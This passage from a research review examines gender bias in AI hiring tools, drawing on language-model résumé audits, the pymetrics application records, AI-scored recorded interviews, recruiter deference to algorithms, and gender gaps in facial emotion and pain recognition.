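| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | A job advertisement without résumés | "Mr." or "Ms." | India | Most models favour men, more so in better-paid jobs |
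| *Automating inequality?* | Résumés written by models | Stated, with names as a check | US | Near zero on average, with opposite gaps by occupation |
| Gao and colleagues | One short profile, no job description | Name | US | Most models slightly favour women |
| Rozado | Two CVs of similar quality | Name | 70 professions | Favours women |

Paired judgements can produce larger gaps than single ones, as they did in Rozado's audit. This could explain why Wang and colleagues, who used pairs, report a larger advantage than most audits of single applications.

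Whether a study states gender or uses names usually matters less, and in Rozado's audit it made little difference. In *Automating inequality?*, five of the six models still gave women lower pay suggestions in occupations with large pay gaps when a name replaced the stated gender. The pattern reversed for GPT 5.4, so a result based on stated gender may not hold for every screener that sees only a name.

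The instructions around the question can matter far more. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama-3.1 to answer as a disagreeable person, it chose women 11% of the time, down from 41%. When they told it to be highly open to experience, it chose women more than 95% of the time. The prompt gave the model little other information, so its answer was easy to change, and its answers would probably vary less if it were given full résumés. Still, two auditors who word the same prompt differently could get opposite results.

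Newer models may also have smaller average gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in models from 2026, and most of the models in *Automating inequality?* are also recent, while Wang and colleagues studied models from 2025 or earlier. But opposite gaps in different occupations can average out to near zero, and Vohra and Ravikiran pooled 12 hiring profiles, so their result does not rule out such gaps.

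The conflict over occupations remains unexplained. Wang and colleagues and the Bocconi team both studied the US labour market and both stated the candidate's gender, so differences in country or in how gender was indicated don't explain it. *Automating inequality?* finds that women do worse than men in the most male-dominated occupations. In the regression by Wang and colleagues, the women's share of an occupation had no significant effect on how instruction-tuned models treated women. The regression predicts that, at average pay, the models would choose women about 11% more often even in the most male-dominated occupation. If gaps favouring women in some occupations cancelled out gaps favouring men in others, the average across a sample of 177 occupations should also be near zero, so cancellation can't explain the difference.

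The Bocconi team also found that changing only the stated gender could change a score, so the two studies disagree about the label itself as well as the wording of the résumés. The main remaining explanations are the form of the judgement and the choice of models. Llama 3.3 70B is in both studies, so researchers could have it score a set of résumés in one run, choose between pairs of the same résumés in another, and compare the results for each occupation.

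The audits also disagree about whether models favour women more or less as pay rises. In the US study by Wang and colleagues, the advantage for women grows by about 2% with each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of an occupation's hourly wage. In the Indian study, most models steer women towards lower-paid work. The two labour markets differ, and only the US study gave the models any evidence of candidates' abilities. A model that relies on stereotypes when it has no information about a candidate could plausibly favour a well-qualified woman when given her résumé. Testing this would require adding résumés to the Indian job advertisements.

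## What happens when employers use these tools?

The audits of language models used invented applicants or altered applications. Evidence from actual hiring is much scarcer because vendors and employers rarely release their records. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the largest set of records from pymetrics, under an agreement that gave the company no power to veto the findings. It covers 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The software treated women and men almost alike overall, but for many positions it had an adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants of either gender.

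### Four million applications

Pymetrics, which scored gameplay and not résumés, recommended 55.1% of women's applications and 55.7% of men's.

| Group | Applications recommended | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55.1% | 17 (1.75%) | 0.6% |
| Men | 55.7% | 1 (0.10%) | 0.02% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 56 (8.5%) | 43.8% |
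| Black men | 52.0% | 71 (9.7%) | 35.4% |
| Asian women | 51.9% | 57 (6.7%) | 19.6% |
| Asian men | 54.1% | 45 (5.2%) | 19.5% |
| Hispanic women | 56.7% | 8 (1.2%) | 2.7% |
| Hispanic men | 56.8% | 9 (1.3%) | 4.3% |
| White women | 58.2% | 3 (0.4%) | 0.7% |
| White men | 58.3% | 4 (0.5%) | 0.9% |

The counts of positions already allow for multiple testing, so chance probably explains at most about one of the 17 with adverse impact against women. Women sent 4,825 applications to those 17 positions. If the software had recommended women at the same rate as men, another 1,218 of these applications would have gone through. That gap of about 25 percentage points is serious for the women concerned, but it affected only one in 700 of all women's applications.

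Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published an analysis that pooled all positions and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law. For race, pooling hid the gaps at individual positions. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Sorting the positions into broad occupational groups still hid nearly all the adverse impact.

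Pooling hid much less about gender. Men's impact ratio averaged 0.98 across positions, not 1, so men were not the most recommended group for every position. Some gaps favoured women and offset gaps that favoured men, but few in either direction were large enough to count as adverse impact.

The figures for Black women need more care because they are based on a different comparison group. The test for women compares them with the most recommended gender in each position, usually men, while the test for Black women compares them with the most recommended combination of race and gender. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of Black women, 50% of Black men, 56% of white women and 64% of white men for a position, with equal numbers of white women and men. The rate for white applicants as a whole is 60%, so Black applicants as a whole have an impact ratio of 50 ÷ 60, or 0.83, which passes. Compared with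 white men, Black women and Black men each have a ratio of 0.78, which fails.

This explains how only 25.9% of all Black applicants' applications could go to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants when the shares for Black women and Black men separately are both higher. The 43.8% for Black women is therefore not comparable with the 0.6% for women in general. Black women's applications were more concentrated in the affected positions, but the figure is not mainly a gender gap, since the software recommended Black women slightly more often than Black men. Bommasani and colleagues likewise conclude that the disparities resemble those for each racial group, whatever the applicant's gender.

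About half of the applicants have no recorded gender, and judging from the percentages, the test for women included only about 970 of the 1,746 positions. The result could change if women who left the gender field blank fared differently, or if gaps were more common in the excluded positions.

Pymetrics also tried to remove bias from each model before using it. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. That process may be why the gender gap was small, and a vendor that skips it could have a much larger gap. The records also end in 2022, before employers widely used language models for screening, and a gap in game scores is poor evidence about a gap in résumé scores.

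Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for up to 330 days and reused them, and 42 of its models served positions at more than one company. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, more than independent decisions would produce. This pattern probably applies more widely. Bommasani and colleagues then had the company score a sample of 939 applicants with 495 models. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations, but someone applying to jobs similar to those they had chosen would need 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of a recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. They don't break these results down by gender, but if a vendor's models did undervalue a woman, applying elsewhere would help her less than she might expect.

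### When software chooses whom to interview

The pymetrics records cannot show whom the employers would have chosen without the software. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, compared candidate selection with and without an algorithm at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained the algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would receive a job offer. The algorithm used education, work history and the other words on the résumé, but not names or demographic data.

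The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and selected roughly 800 with at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer. A random half of these automatically got an interview, while the company's screeners judged the other half as usual. Neither the candidates nor the interviewers knew about the experiment. The screeners would have rejected about 30% of the candidates the algorithm selected. When those candidates got an interview anyway, they were 14% more likely to pass than candidates selected by both the algorithm and the screeners.

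Cowgill reports that the algorithm increased hiring of women, as well as racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. This is evidence that such software can help women, but the paper gives no figure for them and is an unfinished draft with some numbers still missing.

That is surprising after Amazon's experience, since this algorithm also learned from a company's past decisions. Cowgill attributes the result to recruiters being inconsistent as well as biased. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly has one interview to give and must choose between a woman who would pass 60% of the time and a man who would pass 30% of the time. The recruiter prefers men and picks the woman in only 40% of cases. The company's records will show offers to 24% of the women (40% × 60%) and 18% of the men (60% × 30%). An algorithm trained on those records will favour women, even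 though the recruiter favoured men.

If the recruiter had picked the woman only 20% of the time, the figures would be 12% and 24%, and the algorithm would learn to favour men. It would also favour men if the women and men were equally good, because the men would still have had more interviews and so more offers. The mechanism therefore works only when the rejected group is clearly better and recruiters sometimes interview its members. Cowgill adds that it can fail if the interviewers are biased too, because their offers then understate how good the women are.

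### The same interviews, scored twice

In spring 2024, Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised real jobs in the US for programmers, web designers and content creators, and 3,296 people applied (*A Brave New World of Hiring*, 2026). Most were invited to a recorded interview, in which applicants answer five set questions on video or audio with no interviewer present.

A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters scored the same 1,019 interviews using the same criteria. The tool came from a platform that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used, and its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts. It used only the transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, so they could usually tell whether the applicant was a woman.

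The tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men. The recruiters scored men 0.11 standard deviations higher than women, a difference that falls just short of significance (p = 0.08). Together with the effect of the interview itself, this changed the share of women at each stage:

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Applied | About 44% |
| Completed a recorded interview | 41% |
| Recruiters' top quarter | 37% |
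| AI tool's top quarter | 52% |

The difference is larger in the top tenth, where women made up 58% of the tool's choices and 37% of the recruiters'. But the recruiters gave so many tied scores that their top tenth and top quarter were the same people, so comparing the top quarters is fairer.

The recruiters may have undervalued women, or the tool may have overvalued them. To find out which scores were better, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role. The same increase in the recruiters' scores was associated with a 3.9-point difference, which fell to about 1 point when the analysis included both scores. These results suggest that the tool predicted better, but the difference between the two scores was significant only at the 10%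 level.

The tool's scores also predicted success about equally well among women and among men. That doesn't justify the higher scores for women, because adding the same bonus to every woman's score would leave the tool ranking women against each other just as well. A better test would check whether women and men with the same score went on to do equally well, though even that would be imperfect, because the employers who later hired them may have discriminated too.

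### Who drops out, and who never applies

A screening tool cannot help a woman who withdraws before it assesses her. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned some applicants to a control group that only had to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85% did so. Only 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it, while 68% of the 94 people invited to a live online interview took part.

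Women and men in the control group were about equally likely to continue, but among applicants invited to a recorded interview, men were 5.1 percentage points more likely than women to complete it. AI scoring does not seem to explain this gap. Completion was 3 points lower when applicants were told that AI, rather than a recruiter, would score their answers, but this difference was not significant, and the gender gap did not differ detectably between AI-scored and recruiter-scored interviews.

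To look for an explanation, the researchers showed invitations to 606 people with relevant skills. People who read an invitation to a recorded interview expected more competition than those who read one to a live interview, estimating that 35% of applicants had been invited rather than 21%. They also rated the process as less fair, at 6.6 out of ten compared with 7.8. Among both women and men, those who expected more competition or thought the process less fair were less willing to take part. This helps explain why so many people dropped out, but not why more women did.

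Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied a different format, in which an AI agent interviews the applicant in real time. Someone who dislikes talking to a camera with nobody there may not mind an interviewer that responds, so the 5.1-point gap may not apply to these interviews.

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) had earlier found nearly the opposite in two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. Using AI to assess applicants narrowed the gender gap in completed applications. Their survey evidence suggests that women expected less bias from AI than from a human evaluator.

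In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) more directly tested the decision to apply, though for a small sum of money rather than a job. They recruited 1,191 people in Britain, who each wrote a short application about their performance on an arithmetic task. Each person then chose between a guaranteed £4 and a competition that paid £16 to the best-rated of four candidates and nothing to the others. They made this choice four times, once for each way of rating the applications.

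| Who rates the application | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| A person who sees ChatGPT's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| ChatGPT, after seeing a person's score | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| ChatGPT alone | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Moving from a person to ChatGPT alone reduced applications by 4.6 points among women and 3.2 among men. Irlenbusch and colleagues describe the effect as stronger for women, but a rough calculation from the reported p-values suggests that chance could easily produce the 1.4-point difference. There is much stronger evidence that AI puts off some applicants than that it puts off women more than men.

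The effect was largest among people who disliked competition, meaning those who had earlier chosen a fixed rate of pay for the arithmetic task over a winner-takes-all contest. Women in this group received the highest ChatGPT scores of any group, yet fewer than one in five applied when ChatGPT alone rated applicants. Competitive men were just as likely to apply whoever did the rating. Since 37% of the men and 31% of the women were competitive by this measure, AI screening could make a pool of applicants slightly more male even if it scored everyone fairly.

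Telling applicants whether the evaluator would know their gender made no detectable difference. For women, however, the margins of error include effects of around 7 points in either direction, so this is weak evidence that hiding gender has no effect.

These experiments conflict less than they seem to, because a woman's reaction probably depends on whether she expects an algorithm or a human to treat her more fairly. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite research in which women preferred an algorithm more strongly when the human evaluator was a man, and other work in which women applied less when they knew that an algorithm might be biased. Using a debiased algorithm removed that gap. An employer who announces AI screening could therefore attract women or deter them.

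### Do recruiters follow the recommendation?

Many employers leave the final decision to a person, who could in principle correct the software's mistakes. Cowgill tested how much knowing the algorithm's recommendations affected screeners' decisions. When screeners didn't know what the algorithm had recommended, they agreed with 60% of its choices, excluding candidates who had withdrawn. When they knew, they agreed with 85%. They had no information about how the algorithm worked or how well it had performed.

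Deferring was reasonable in that case, because once Cowgill accounted for the algorithm's score, the screeners' ratings did not help predict who would pass the interviews. But people may defer as readily to software that is wrong.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people simulated AI recommendations that favoured candidates of particular races for 16 occupations. People followed the biased advice about nine times out of ten, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Those who had first taken an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links a group with a trait, chose disfavoured candidates 13% more often. TechRepublic's headline calls the participants recruiters, but Wilson and colleagues describe them only as people, and experienced recruiters might be more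 sceptical.

Recruiters might also pay less attention when they use these tools. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that recruiters have less reason to make an effort when an AI system is better, so a very good system can lead to worse joint decisions than a mediocre one. To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite another study in which algorithmic advice influenced recruiters more than they admitted.

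None of these experiments tested recommendations biased by gender. A recruiter would probably find a small gender bias harder to resist than an obvious racial one, because it would be harder to notice. If software picks the woman (or the man) in 53 of every 100 pairs of otherwise identical candidates, no single recommendation looks wrong, and the bias is visible only in records of many decisions.

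Recruiters' reliance on software can also help women. In the earlier experiments by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, evaluators scored women lower than men when they could see names, and the gap closed when they also saw the applicants' AI scores. The effect on women depends on whether the software or the recruiter is more biased.

### From an audit to a job offer

An audit that submits altered applications compares software with perfect equality, but an employer has to compare it with the people who would otherwise do the screening. Cowgill shows mathematically that an algorithm that penalises a group can still increase the number of people hired from that group, if recruiters penalised it more. Conversely, replacing recruiters who strongly favour women with a model that slightly favours them would reduce the number of women hired, although an audit would show that the model favours women.

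An audit that changes only the applicant's name can also miss a gap between the scores of real men and women. The interview tool that Avery and colleagues tested does not receive the applicant's gender, so changing the name would not change the score, yet it scored women's answers higher than men's. The women may have given better answers, or the tool may give higher scores to a way of speaking that is more common among women.

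Even an accurately measured callback gap can differ from the gap in hiring. A difference of 2 percentage points at screening shrinks if recruiters reconsider the rejected candidates, and grows if a second tool with the same bias scores the interview. The gap also applies only to people who complete the application. To estimate lost interviews from an audit, a researcher would need to know which model each employer uses, where the employer sets the cut-off and how often its recruiters overrule the result.

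No public record of that kind covers language models used as screeners. Stanford HAI notes that vendors are already building new tools on these models, which the pymetrics data do not cover. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data, because pymetrics provided its records voluntarily and the research then found evidence of racial disparities in its product.

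## Do emotion recognisers read women's and men's faces equally well?

Emotion recognisers usually don't read women's and men's faces equally well, and the direction of the gap depends on the emotion. Several recognisers are more likely to label women than men as happy, and so are the people who annotate training photographs. The pattern tends to reverse for anger.

Employers used this software in recorded video interviews. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (Chen and Joo, 2021) describes a growing number of companies whose algorithms evaluated applicants' facial expressions, voices and choice of words to predict their skills and personality. HireVue, the best-known vendor, announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. It said its language analysis had improved so much that facial analysis no longer added significantly to the predictions.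 The commercial interview tool that Avery and colleagues tested in 2024 also did not analyse faces and used only transcripts.

Other tools still analyse faces, although EU law now prohibits most emotion recognition at work. An employer could also upload a frame from an interview video to a general-purpose model and ask what the applicant feels. None of the studies below tested a product that scores interviews. They show how recognisers perform on faces in research collections, so any effect on hiring is a guess.

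### Current models

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, can label facial expressions without special training, but their accuracy depends heavily on the pictures. In EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, GPT-4o identified 86% of the expressions in a set of posed photographs, Gemini 2.0 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. In the benchmark reported in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 both scored below 25%, mostly because the faces were blurry, while four other models scored above 60%. Most models recognised happiness more than 80% of the time and almost never recognised contempt. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) traces part of this weakness to training data, since models mistake rare emotions for ones whose names are more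 common.

There is less evidence about gender. In the draft manuscript *Do Vision Language Models See Emotions Like Humans?*, Tae, Park and Choi (2026) generated images of 240 invented people, half of them women, each with a neutral face and five emotional expressions. Six models then judged the 1,440 images. Patterns of demographic bias differed between models, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's. For race, the accuracy gap was 3.9 percentage points in the two commercial models and between 4.8 and 9.4 points in the ones that run locally.

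Sadness was especially hard to recognise. Models that answered directly recognised 9% to 27% of the sad faces, while models that reasoned first recognised 55% to 58%.

Researchers can match generated faces of women and men exactly, but each face's label records only the expression they asked an image generator to draw. If the generator draws women's anger more faintly than men's, a recogniser will seem worse at reading women's faces.

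Models also rely on shortcuts, such as whether a person's teeth are visible. *Reading Smiles* (2025) tested ten vision-language models on photographs annotated for visible teeth, and performance dropped when the teeth were not visible. If women show their teeth in photographs more often than men do, this reliance alone would produce a gender gap.

*Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* (Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2025) paired 400 neutral faces with descriptions of about 2,100 events and asked four models what the person would feel. The models reproduced racial stereotypes, with more skew for darker skin. This tests which emotions a model attributes to a person rather than how well it reads a face, but an employer who asks a model about an applicant's blank expression may get a similarly stereotyped answer.

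### Guessing gender is a different task

The best-known result about gender and facial analysis concerns gender classification, not emotion recognition. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial gender classifiers on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst program classified about 35% of the darker-skinned women as men.

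We cannot tell from that rate whether the same software would have recognised those women's smiles, because the photographs had no emotion labels and the programs were classifying gender. A shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data could harm both tasks, which is a good reason to test emotion recognisers on these women's faces, but the results might differ.

Current models make far fewer mistakes about gender. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models on images of 120 women and 120 men from one collection. Three did slightly worse on women. Gemini 2.5 Flash misclassified seven women and one man, Phi-4 eight women and three men, and Qwen 2.5 Omni seven women and three men. Gemma 3n misclassified one woman and two men. On a second collection, Phi-4 was right only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

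Researchers studying emotion recognition sometimes use a gender classifier to sort faces into women's and men's. Chen and Joo trained one that was 94.5% accurate. If its errors are random, each group will include some faces from the other, making any real gap in emotion recognition between women's and men's faces look smaller than it is.

### Six networks and ten people

Domnich and Anbarjafari (2021), in *Responsible AI*, give the most detailed results by emotion and gender. They used videos of 50 people, each showing six emotions, once genuinely and once faked. The standard face-detection program they first used could not detect the people with dark skin, so they replaced it. They trained six neural networks on 40 of the people and tested the networks on the other ten, five women and five men. They merged anger, disgust and contempt into one category, "upset", because the three are hard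 to tell apart.

The table averages their six networks. "Wrongly assigned" is the share of videos showing some other emotion that the networks gave this label.

| Emotion | Detected in women | Detected in men | Wrongly assigned to women | Wrongly assigned to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 90% | 70% | 12% | 7% |
| Sad | 67% | 37% | 8% | 4% |
| Surprised | 58% | 65% | 4% | 8% |
| Upset | 72% | 82% | 14% | 31% |

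Overall, the networks classified 72% of the women's videos correctly and 63% of the men's. They missed three times as many happy men as happy women. They also wrongly labelled men as upset roughly twice as often as women, so an interview tool that marked down upset faces would have treated these men worse.

Domnich and Anbarjafari conclude that the networks recognised happiness almost equally well in both genders. They compared accuracy, which also counts every sad, surprised or upset video that a network correctly did not label happy. Three-quarters of the videos showed those other emotions, so accuracy for happiness was 89% for women and 88% for men despite the 20-point gap in detecting happy videos.

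The choice of measure also changed which network looked fairest. ResNet3D was the least biased and VGGFace the most biased by equal opportunity and equalised odds, but VGG16 was the least biased by equal accuracy, which the paper labels demographic parity. The gaps within a single network could be large. VGGFace detected all of the women's sad videos and 40% of the men's. For upset videos, it detected 40% of the women's and 80% of the men's.

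These figures depend heavily on who was filmed. Each network's detection rate is based on ten videos of five people, so one person with an unusual frown can move it by 20 points. Averaging over six networks doesn't help much, because all six were tested on the same faces. To the researchers' surprise, networks trained only on women were more accurate overall for men, perhaps because the five men in the test had clearer expressions.

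*The gender view of AI*, from the University of Jena, describes a study that found a similar difference for happiness. Computer scientists and doctors asked 36 healthy volunteers to show different emotions, added scans of 36 patients with paralysis on one side of the face, and examined two widely used recognisers. The score for "happy" was higher on average for women, and the score for "disgusted" was lower for men. These are differences in the software's internal scores, and the women may simply have smiled more broadly.

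Age may be a bigger problem than gender. Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022), in *Female, white, 27?*, evaluated two recognisers and found a slight gender bias but a much stronger age bias, with the best results for people under 34 and a sharp decline after that. The two biases can be hard to separate because, in the collections they combined, most people under 22 were women and people over 34 tended to be men. A recogniser that does badly on older faces may therefore appear to do badly on men.

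### When most of the angry faces are men

One source of these gaps is the choice of training photographs. In *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022) examined FER+, a popular collection of more than 32,000 small greyscale images from internet searches. By their estimate, women make up 50.1% of the faces overall but only 36% of the angry ones, while men make up only 39% of the happy ones.

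To find out how much this matters, they first made a balanced version in which half of the faces for every emotion were women's. They then removed angry women, angry men, happy women or happy men in steps. At each step they also removed some faces showing other emotions, which shrank the collection but kept the mix of emotions the same, and they compared the results with those from a balanced version of the same size. They trained a network ten times on each version and tested it on the same set of images. These are the extreme cases:

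| Missing from the training images | Emotion tested | Recognised in women | Recognised in men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (balanced) | Angry | 73% | 76% |
| All angry women | Angry | 52% | 81% |
| All angry men | Angry | 76% | 56% |
| Nothing (balanced) | Happy | 88% | 88% |
| All happy women | Happy | 78% | 89% |
| All happy men | Happy | 88% | 73% |

A network trained without images of angry women still recognised about half of the angry women it was tested on. Leaving out those images lowered recognition of angry women by about 21 percentage points and raised recognition of angry men by 5. Much of what the network learned about anger from men's faces therefore carried over to women's. Recognition of angry women also fell, from 73% to 68%, when the training images instead lacked happy men, perhaps because a woman's face had become stronger evidence of happiness.

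Small imbalances had little effect. For anger, the gap stayed near its normal level when the researchers removed up to about 20% of the women, which left women as 44% of the angry faces. For happiness, they could remove up to about 40% of the men, which left men as 38% of the happy faces. By these limits, the real FER+ collection is just inside the safe range for happiness and well outside it for anger, so a network trained on it as published would probably be worse at recognising anger in women than in men.

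Balancing the images did not remove every gap. In the balanced version, the network recognised disgust in 45% of disgusted men and 37% of disgusted women. This result varied widely between training runs because FER+ contains so few disgusted faces, and the Jena study found lower disgust scores for men. It is therefore unclear whether emotion recognisers read disgust better in men or in women.

### The same smile under two labels

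A recogniser trained on equal numbers of happy women and men could still learn to treat them differently if the annotators applied a lower standard for happiness to one gender. Chen and Joo cite psychology experiments that gave reason to expect this. People perceived women's faces as happier than men's when the smiles were equally intense, and were quicker to detect anger on men's faces and happiness on women's.

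Annotator bias is difficult to show in a set of photographs, because the women in them may really be smiling more. If annotators label 40% of the women and 30% of the men happy, the difference could come from the people's expressions or from the annotators' bias. Chen and Joo separated these explanations by comparing women and men with the same facial muscle movements.

They relied on the Facial Action Coding System, which describes a face as a set of muscle movements called action units. Happiness corresponds to action unit 6, which raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes, together with action unit 12, which pulls up the corners of the lips. Labels are unbiased, on their definition, if

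P(labelled happy | action units 6 and 12, woman) = P(labelled happy | action units 6 and 12, man)

They used a program called OpenFace to detect the movements, so they first had to rule out bias in OpenFace. On 24,600 images annotated by trained coders, it detected raised cheeks with 86.0% accuracy in women and 85.9% in men, and raised lip corners with 88.5% accuracy in women and 88.7% in men. Neither difference was significant. They then sorted the faces in five well-known collections by which movements were present and compared the labels within each group. The table shows the results for faces with both movements.

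| Collection | Origin of the images | Women labelled happy | Men labelled happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | Laboratory | 77.1% | 83.8% |
| CFD | Laboratory | 89.0% | 88.4% |
| ExpW | Web | 87.0% | 80.1% |
| RAF-DB | Web | 90.5% | 80.8% |
| AffectNet, labelled by people | Web | 86.0% | 77.8% |
| AffectNet, labelled by software | Web | 93.4% | 90.7% |

In every web collection, annotators or software labelled women happy significantly more often than men who made the same facial movements. The gap was often wider for ambiguous smiles. When only the lip corners were raised, AffectNet's annotators labelled 72.5% of women happy, compared with 60.8% of men. Men were more likely to be labelled angry in every web collection. The software-labelled part of AffectNet has a similar bias because the software learned from the human labels.

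Chen and Joo found no significant bias in the laboratory collections and credit the experts who vet such images. However, the collections are small, which weakens that conclusion. Among the CFD faces with only the lip corners raised, 48.7% of the women and 38.3% of the men were labelled "happy". This gap is about as large as those in the web collections, but there were too few faces to rule out chance.

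The smiles may also not have been the same. Two faces can both count as having raised lip corners although one smile is broader, so Chen and Joo repeated the analysis with the intensity of each movement, and gender still predicted the label. But they did not hold everything else constant. Visible teeth, for example, might influence annotators, as they influence the models in *Reading Smiles*, and would not show up in these two movements. Pahl and colleagues also found a slight gender bias in OpenFace, one of the two programs they tested, though the bias would have to be much larger for these two movements to explain gaps of 7 to 12 points.

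A further experiment by Chen and Joo links the labels to a recogniser's output. They trained a network on ExpW and tested it on a version of CFD in which 36.3% of the women and the same share of the men were happy. The network classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy. They then changed labels in ExpW at random until women and men with the same facial movements were equally likely to be labelled happy, and trained the network again. This time it classified 36.6% of the women and 36.0% of the men as happy, which removed nearly all of the 5.7-point gap. However, they had also evened out the number of women and men with each combination of movements before retraining, so the label changes may not explain the whole improvement.

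Some gaps in accuracy may come from the faces themselves. *The mirror of the soul?* tested how well women judged emotions from photographs of eyes. It found no overall difference in accuracy between female and male eyes, but the viewers recognised sadness better in women's. Domnich and Anbarjafari's networks were also much better at detecting sadness in women. If women show sadness more clearly, recognisers would detect it better in women even with perfect labels and balanced data.

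### Are the labels right in the first place?

These comparisons all assume that somebody knows what the person in the picture felt. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists challenged that assumption in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the psychological evidence. They accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the way people express anger varies across cultures, across situations and even within one person, and a scowl often communicates something other than an emotion, so a face alone is weak evidence of what a person feels.

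If that is right, equal accuracy may not make a program fair. Suppose 100 women and 100 men give the same polite smile in an interview, and 50 in each group are actually pleased. Annotators label 85 of the women and 75 of the men happy, and a program learns to reproduce these labels perfectly. Measured against those labels, it is 100% accurate for both genders. Yet it has wrongly called at least 35 women and at least 25 men happy, and it gives women an advantage wherever being rated happy raises a candidate's score.

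Even experts disagree about which emotions a face shows. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, 2026) examined a benchmark of 2,500 generated portraits in which four psychology experts had rated each face on 40 emotions. The benchmark's standard prompt required every model to name exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that detected three had to add 22 more, each of which counted against it. The paper found that obtaining the models' ratings differently can raise their agreement with the experts from below the experts' agreement with one another to above it. But because the people in the portraits are invented, agreement with experts cannot show that any of them is actually sad.

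If emotion recognition software is designed to predict how a face looks to other people, those people's stereotypes become part of the correct answer. Defenders can argue that this is still the right goal, and that annotators' labels are therefore the right target. They can cite Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, who reported in 2020 that viewers could distinguish 28 emotions in naturalistic expressions. An employer hiring receptionists might also reasonably care how visitors will perceive them. But if visitors find a woman's smile happier than an identical one on a man, accurate software will score her higher.

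Another response is to drop emotion labels and report only muscle movements, which trained coders can describe without guessing at feelings. This would remove much of the annotator bias that Chen and Joo found. However, fully coding one minute of video can take up to 30 minutes, according to Pahl and colleagues. The employer would also learn only things like how often an applicant's lip corners rose, which is useful only if it predicts job performance.

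A more limited defence is that a weak signal can still be informative across many people. A shop might learn from a thousand faces that customers dislike a new layout, even if the software misreads a third of the faces. But an interview tool assesses one applicant at a time, so its errors can't average out. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) cautions that its findings are not evidence that such models can reliably assess individuals in employment.

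For hiring, Barrett's objection seems to me stronger than the replies to it.

None of them shows that a facial emotion score predicts job performance. HireVue had a commercial incentive to find that it did, but concluded that the visual part added little. Measuring the gender gap is still worthwhile, because software that cannot reliably recognise anyone's emotions can still cause one gender to lose more interviews than the other.

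### Pain, where the patient can be asked

Pain might be easier to label reliably than happiness or anger, since a doctor can ask the patient to rate it from 0 to 10. In *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection*, Green, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained four models to decide from the face whether a video frame showed pain, using 48,398 frames of 13 women and 12 men with shoulder pain. The rates below come from the paper's counts of correct and incorrect answers.

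| Model | Women's pain missed | Men's pain missed | False alarms, women | False alarms, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 2.6% | 5.2% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Convolutional network | 6.5% | 14.5% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Linear support vector machine | 9.4% | 17.0% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Non-linear support vector machine | 9.5% | 18.6% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

All four models missed men's pain about twice as often as women's, although each model's overall accuracy for men and women differed by at most one percentage point. A hospital that relied on such a model would be more likely to overlook pain in men than in women.

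The models also gave women more false alarms, so they predicted "pain" more readily for women in general. This is probably because about 23% of the women's test frames showed pain, compared with 11% of the men's, and a model trained for accuracy can exploit that difference, as the biography classifiers did with surgeons. The researchers report that generating extra pain images to balance the training data made the gender imbalance worse. The same 25 patients appear in both the training and the test frames, so the models would probably do worse on new patients, and the gap could change.

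The labels turn out to be only partly firmer. Green and colleagues did not use the patients' own ratings. They used a standard formula that adds up the intensity of coded muscle movements:

pain score = lowered brow + the stronger of raised cheeks and tightened eyelids + the stronger of wrinkled nose and raised upper lip + closed eyes

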